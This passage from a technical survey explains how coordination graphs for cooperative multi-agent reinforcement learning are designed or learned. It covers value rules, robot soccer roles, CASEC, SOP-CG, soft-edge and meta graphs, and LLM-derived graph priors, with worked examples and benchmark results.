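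In the pursuit task, predators trained with the four methods that use pairwise payoffs caught between 3 and 4.6 prey, while those trained with the other three methods caught none. Predators have to learn that an attack is worth making when another predator attacks too, and a pairwise payoff function can represent this. Seeing more of the grid doesn't help a predator that has learned to expect a penalty whenever it attacks.

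## What if the interactions change, or nobody knows them?

If the interactions change with the state, a designer can write rules that add and remove edges to match. If nobody knows the interactions, the team can connect every pair of agents, or learn from experience which connections matter. Learned sparse graphs have beaten the fully connected graph on several tasks with ten or more agents, but sparse graphs have also failed where the full graph succeeded.

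### Rules that switch edges on and off

Two robots have to coordinate when they meet in a narrow hallway, but not when they are in different rooms. An ordinary coordination graph connects them in both cases because one payoff function covers every state. *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller, 2002) avoids this by writing the team's value as a sum of value rules, terms that apply only when their conditions hold. Sparse cooperative Q-learning later used the same kind of rule. In the paper's example, the team loses 1,000 if the two robots face each other in the hallway and both move forward.

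Suppose each robot also earns the team 10 by moving forward. The best joint action then depends on where the robots are:

| Situation | Rules that apply | Edge | Best joint action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing each other in the hallway | 10 per moving robot, −1,000 if both move | Yes | One moves, one waits | 10 |
| Anywhere else | 10 per moving robot | No | Both move | 20 |

The agents observe the state and discard every rule whose conditions it doesn't meet. Outside the hallway, this removes the only rule that mentions both robots, so the edge between them disappears and each robot decides alone.

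Edges can also disappear during variable elimination. Suppose one rule adds 5 if agents 1 and 2 both act, and another adds 1 if agent 1 stays idle, agent 2 acts and agent 3 makes a particular choice. Agent 1 can always do at least as well by acting, so eliminating it leaves a single rule, worth 5 if agent 2 acts, and agents 2 and 3 no longer depend on each other. If the values were stored in tables, the same step would produce a function of both agents' actions and keep an edge between them.

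According to Guestrin and colleagues, elimination with rules can take exponentially less computation than elimination with tables. Managing the rules takes extra computation, however, so the method helps mainly when many interactions depend on the situation. Rules are also easy to revise. If a floor is too weak for two robots, for example, the designer adds one rule. But to write rules, the designer has to know when agents interact as well as which ones do.

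### Roles in robot soccer

Value rules need conditions that are either true or false, but soccer players' positions vary continuously. *Non-communicative multi-robot coordination in dynamic environments* (Kok, Spaan and Vlassis, 2005) solves this problem for the University of Amsterdam's simulated soccer team by assigning roles to the players. At every step, the player who can reach the ball soonest takes the active role, as a passer if the ball is close enough to kick and as an interceptor otherwise. Two others become receivers, preferably players near the opponents' goal and within 28 metres of the ball. The remaining seven outfield players are passive and head for set positions.

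The roles determine the graph. Passive players have only one action, so they need no edges, and at most three players have to coordinate. Nine basic rules describe the whole strategy, and they expand to 204 when applied to particular players and directions. A pass is worth 5 to 7 if no opponent blocks it and the receiver moves to meet it, while dribbling forward is worth 2. In one example, the players combine a pass worth 6 with a run worth 5, in which the other receiver moves into position for the next pass.

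Each player ran variable elimination separately, because the simulator restricts communication. The coordinating team played ten matches against a copy of itself whose receivers didn't anticipate passes, winning eight, drawing one and losing one. It completed 94.55% of its passes, compared with 79.76% for the copy. In *Multi-robot decision making using coordination graphs*, Kok, Spaan and Vlassis describe an earlier version that raised pass completion from 64.62% to 82.72%.

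The Amsterdam team won the RoboCup simulation championship in 2003, but the graph was only part of the reason. Against a simple benchmark team, it won by an average of 12.4 to 0 with coordination and 10.6 to 0 without it. Players could see only part of the field during the tournament, so each also used the graph to decide where to look, turning its head towards its neighbours in the graph. Kok and colleagues set all the payoffs by hand and left learning them to future work.

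### Connecting every pair

A designer who doesn't know which agents interact can connect them all. The graph for $n$ agents then has $n(n-1)/2$ edges, which is 28 for eight agents, 190 for twenty and 4,950 for a hundred. Böhmer and colleagues recommend a complete graph for their deep coordination graphs when there is no prior knowledge, and Kang and colleagues also use complete graphs for their non-linear version.

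Böhmer and colleagues tested graphs with fewer edges in their hunting game, with a penalty of 2 for trying to catch prey alone. They compared the full graph with a ring of eight edges, a line of seven and a star of seven. Every run with the full graph learned the task. With the sparse graphs, some runs found near-optimal policies and others earned nothing.

The suggested explanation is that in the failed runs, the only successful catches during early exploration were by hunters who didn't share an edge, so no payoff function could learn that joint attempts are rewarded. The hunters then stopped trying, as VDN's hunters did, which left the payoff functions with no further catches to learn from. This is plausible, because a random pair of hunters shares an edge only 25% of the time in a line or star. If early exploration produced three catches by random pairs, all three would be by pairs without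 an edge 42% of the time.

The star also suggests that edges may matter more for discovering a behaviour than for carrying it out. Hunters leave the grid after a catch, so once the central hunter makes a catch, the remaining hunters share no edges. Any further catches depend on hunters having learned to attack when they see a partner beside the prey, and per-agent values can express that behaviour.

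With eight agents, the choice of graph barely affected the running time because a graphics processor evaluates all the pairs together. In larger teams, the full graph needs many more messages, and max-plus becomes less reliable at finding the best joint action.

### Keeping the edges with the most influence

Context-aware sparse coordination graphs, or CASEC, learn a payoff function for every pair but search over only some of them. Wang and colleagues score each pair by how much one agent's choice changes the payoff of the other's action:

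$$\zeta_{ij}=\max_{a_i}\operatorname{Var}_{a_j}\big[q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\big].$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the payoff function in the current situation, and the variance is over agent $j$'s actions, weighted equally. Suppose agent $j$ has two actions. If some action of agent $i$ has a payoff of 0 under one and 10 under the other, the variance is 25. If the payoffs are 4 and 6, the variance is 1. At every step, CASEC keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to a preset fraction of all edges, and runs max-sum on them.

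Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that removing an edge leaves the two agents' actions unchanged. The bound rises as the variance falls, which supports removing low-variance edges first. It doesn't guarantee that removing any particular edge will leave the actions unchanged.

High variance doesn't always mean that two agents need to coordinate. If the payoff is 10 whenever agent $j$ chooses action 1, whatever agent $i$ does, the variance is again 25, yet agent $j$ could choose correctly alone if its utility function included the 10. CASEC therefore penalizes the variance of the payoffs during training, which helps move such values into the utilities and keep the payoffs for real interactions.

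Learning the graph can also make training unstable, because errors in the payoffs lead to wrong edges, which then affect how the payoffs are learned. To reduce this instability, Wang and colleagues build the graph from an older copy of the network. They also represent each action by a vector trained to predict the action's effects, so experience with one action improves the estimates for similar ones. Without these vectors, learning diverged on one StarCraft II map.

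Wang and colleagues tuned the fraction of edges to remove for each task in their benchmark. They removed 90% on Sensor, where 15 sensors must scan moving targets together, but only 30% on Gather. On the other four tasks, they removed between 50% and 80%. Removing edges saves only search messages. Scoring a pair still requires both agents' histories, even if CASEC then removes the edge between them.

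On Sensor, CASEC used a tenth of the edges and scanned more targets than a deep coordination graph that used all of them. Removing edges from the trained deep coordination graph didn't change its performance, so its payoff functions had contributed nothing and the sensors were acting on their utilities. On Hallway, though, the full graph did better than CASEC.

CASEC also clearly outperformed the deep coordination graph on two StarCraft II maps. But a full graph with the same action vectors reached similar results after five million steps, so on these maps the sparse graph mainly sped up learning.

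### Choosing a graph that allows exact search

The graphs that CASEC selects can contain loops, so max-sum may still miss the best joint action. Yang and colleagues rule out loops in their self-organised polynomial-time coordination graphs, or SOP-CG. At every step the team picks a graph $G$ from a restricted class along with its joint action:

$$\max_{G\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{\mathbf a}\ \Big[\sum_i q_i(a_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in G}q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\Big].$$

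The class $\mathcal G$ contains either pairings, in which each agent has at most one partner, or trees that connect the whole team. The learner treats the graph as the action of an imaginary extra agent and includes it in the ordinary Q-learning update.

Once they have a graph, both versions find the exact best joint action. With pairings, the team can also find the exact best graph in polynomial time, but with trees it uses a greedy method that may miss the best graph.

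The graph with the highest predicted value can be the wrong one for the team. Suppose four robots each earn 10 by moving, and robots 1 and 2 face each other in the hallway. If the payoff between these two contains the penalty of −1,000, pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives a predicted value of 30, because one robot waits. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 leaves out the penalty and predicts 40, so the team selects this graph and the robots collide. Training can correct the mistake by lowering each robot's utility for moving in the hallway and using the payoff to reward the case where only one moves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong guarantee that the graphs and values converge.

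SOP-CG nevertheless worked well in experiments. In one, the team is divided into groups of three agents. Each agent that chooses action B reduces the team's reward by 0.5, and the team gains 2.5 for each group whose members all choose it, but only some agents have the action available. The tree version reached the best return with between 6 and 21 agents, while the fully connected deep coordination graph did poorly with 15 or more because its search became inaccurate. With 21 agents, a tree has 20 edges, of which at most 14 can lie within the groups, and SOP-CG learned to use all 14.

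The method also did better than CASEC, the deep coordination graph, VDN and QMIX on three of the six tasks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. On Sensor, its return was more than twice that of the next-best method. In Tag, ten agents chase three faster opponents, and the trees changed during the chase. The agents first formed three groups, one per opponent. Later, when only one agent could see two of the opponents, most of the team connected to that agent.

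### Soft edges

Choosing whether to include an edge is a yes-or-no decision, which is hard to train with gradients. Li and colleagues avoid it in their deep implicit coordination graphs by giving every edge a weight between 0 and 1. A neural network turns each agent's observation into a vector $e_i$, and a trainable matrix $W$ determines how much attention agent $i$ pays to agent $j$:

$$\mu_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_i^\top W e_j)}{\sum_k\exp(e_i^\top W e_k)}.$$

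The weights for each agent add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

This graph has no payoff functions, so it gives the agents no factored value to maximise. Li and colleagues gave up the search for the best joint action so that the whole computation would be differentiable and the reward could train the edge weights directly. They train policies instead of Q-functions, and each agent selects its own action. The drawback is that the method doesn't compare joint actions when the team acts. If two actions are good only together, the agents have to learn policies that reliably combine them.

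Sharing observations can help them do this. In a hunting game that penalized lone attempts, Li and colleagues found that an agent's vector predicted another agent's next action better after the graph combined it with the other agents' vectors. Agents also attended more to distant teammates as the penalty increased. With penalties, teams that used the implicit graph learned quickly and reliably, while agents without a graph learned more slowly and ended with worse policies.

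The method doesn't always overcome the penalty. In the later comparison on Pursuit, predators with the implicit graph caught nothing. Li and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a catch, whereas Pursuit gives 1 and takes away 1 for a failed attempt. On average, an attempt in Pursuit therefore earns a positive reward only if a partner joins in more than half the time, which rarely happens while the predators are still exploring.

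### Graphs that decide who shares information

*Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that uses both soft edges and pairwise payoffs. The method starts with several graphs over the whole team and learns weighted mixtures of them. Multiplying these mixtures connects agents through intermediate ones, so agent 1 can receive information from agent 3 via agent 2. The resulting graphs determine how agents combine their observations.

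The value function still has a payoff for every pair of agents, as in a fully connected deep coordination graph. According to the paper, replacing this graph with one that changes during training could break the guarantees of the factored value. The learned graph therefore affects only the information each payoff function receives.

On Gather, the new method succeeded more often than the deep coordination graph, even when the latter was enlarged to a similar number of parameters. The new method did worse when it started from sparse graphs, although a mixture of different sparse shapes did better than copies of one shape. Increasing the rounds of message passing from 8 to 16 didn't help the sparse versions.

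It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from learning the graph's structure. By default, all the starting graphs are complete, so any weighted average of them is the same complete graph. Learned structure can appear only if the starting graphs diverge during training. The paper says the learned patterns are hard to interpret, so part of the gain may come simply from letting agents share observations.

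The method also needs a lot of computation for large teams. In the main experiments, the numbers of starting graphs, parallel mixtures and layers all equal the number of agents, so the leading term in the computation grows with the fifth power of the team size, and doubling the team multiplies it by 32. Using fewer mixtures and layers would reduce the computation, but in tests on Gather, cutting either to one lowered the final success rate.

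The graph can also come from a language model. Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (*Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, 2026) turn each agent's observation into a short text and ask a model which agents would benefit from coordinating. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pair. If an agent's numbers are 0.9 and 0.3 for its two teammates and 0 for itself, the method rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and then adds a weight of 1 for the agent's own observation. A graph neural network uses the weights to combine observations, much as in the implicit graph.

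The tests used four cooperative tasks in a simulated particle world and five open language models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The proposed graphs improved performance across the four tasks, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough. The language model needed no training on the tasks, but a person had to describe each task and write the procedure that turns observations into text. The model also needs every agent's description to propose a graph.

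### What a wrong edge costs

Suppose the graph is missing one edge whose payoff always lies between $l$ and $u$, the other functions are correct, and the search is exact. Leaving out the edge can shift the comparison between two joint actions by at most $u-l$, so the team's choice is worth at most $u-l$ less than the best one. In the hallway, the penalty ranges from −1,000 to 0, so the loss can be at most 1,000. Without the edge, both robots move and the total is −980 instead of 10, a loss of 990.

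A missing edge can do much more harm during learning if it keeps the team from discovering a profitable action, as in the hunting game. CASEC and SOP-CG reduce this danger because they can connect any pair of agents when its payoff becomes important. But they estimate that importance from learned payoffs, so they may still miss an interaction that the team has never experienced.

An unnecessary edge can have a payoff of zero, but the learner has to discover this, and the extra edge can make the search less accurate. A fixed sparse graph can therefore beat the full one, but only if it suits the task. Yang and colleagues trained deep coordination graphs with several fixed shapes. A line did much better than the full graph on Sensor, where it connects most neighbouring sensors, and a star did much better on Disperse, but both shapes did poorly on other tasks.

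### Does a learned graph count as prior knowledge?

A learned graph is a result of training, but people still make choices that affect it:

| Approach | What a person decides | What experience decides |
|---|---|---|
| Value rules in robot soccer | Who interacts, when, and the payoffs | Nothing |
| Fully connected deep coordination graph | To use pairs of agents | The payoffs |
| CASEC | The fraction of edges to keep | The payoffs and which edges to keep |
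| SOP-CG | Pairings or trees | The payoffs and the graph at each step |
| Deep implicit coordination graph | The network's design | How much attention agents pay to one another |
| Deep meta coordination graph | The starting graphs and number of mixtures | The payoffs and how agents share observations |
| Graph from a language model | The descriptions of the task and observations | How to use the proposed graph |

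Some of these choices contain information about the task. Wang and colleagues chose to keep 10% of the edges on Sensor and 70% on Gather after trying different fractions on each. A designer with a new task would have to repeat that search or guess. The language model's graph is closer to traditional prior knowledge because it exists before the agents have learned anything, but it comes from a model trained on human text instead of an expert on the task.

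Like value-decomposition networks (VDN), CASEC, SOP-CG and the deep meta coordination graph learn from the team reward without a list of neighbours, so the difference Sunehag and colleagues saw between VDN and coordination graphs has largely disappeared. CASEC includes the older methods as extremes, since it chooses actions as VDN does when its graph has no edges and searches the full graph when every edge is present.

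Per-agent methods have also adopted graphs, which brings the two approaches closer together. Agents that act separately can train with an implicit graph in the critic, and QMIX can use a learned graph to share observations. The approaches still differ in whether the value function can represent pairs of actions and whether agents communicate when they act.

Knowing the interactions in advance still leaves fewer payoffs to estimate than learning them does. A designer who knows that 20 agents form a chain can train only 19 payoff functions from the start. CASEC and SOP-CG must estimate payoffs for all 190 pairs before choosing which to use, so their sparse graphs simplify the search but don't reduce the number of pairs to evaluate.
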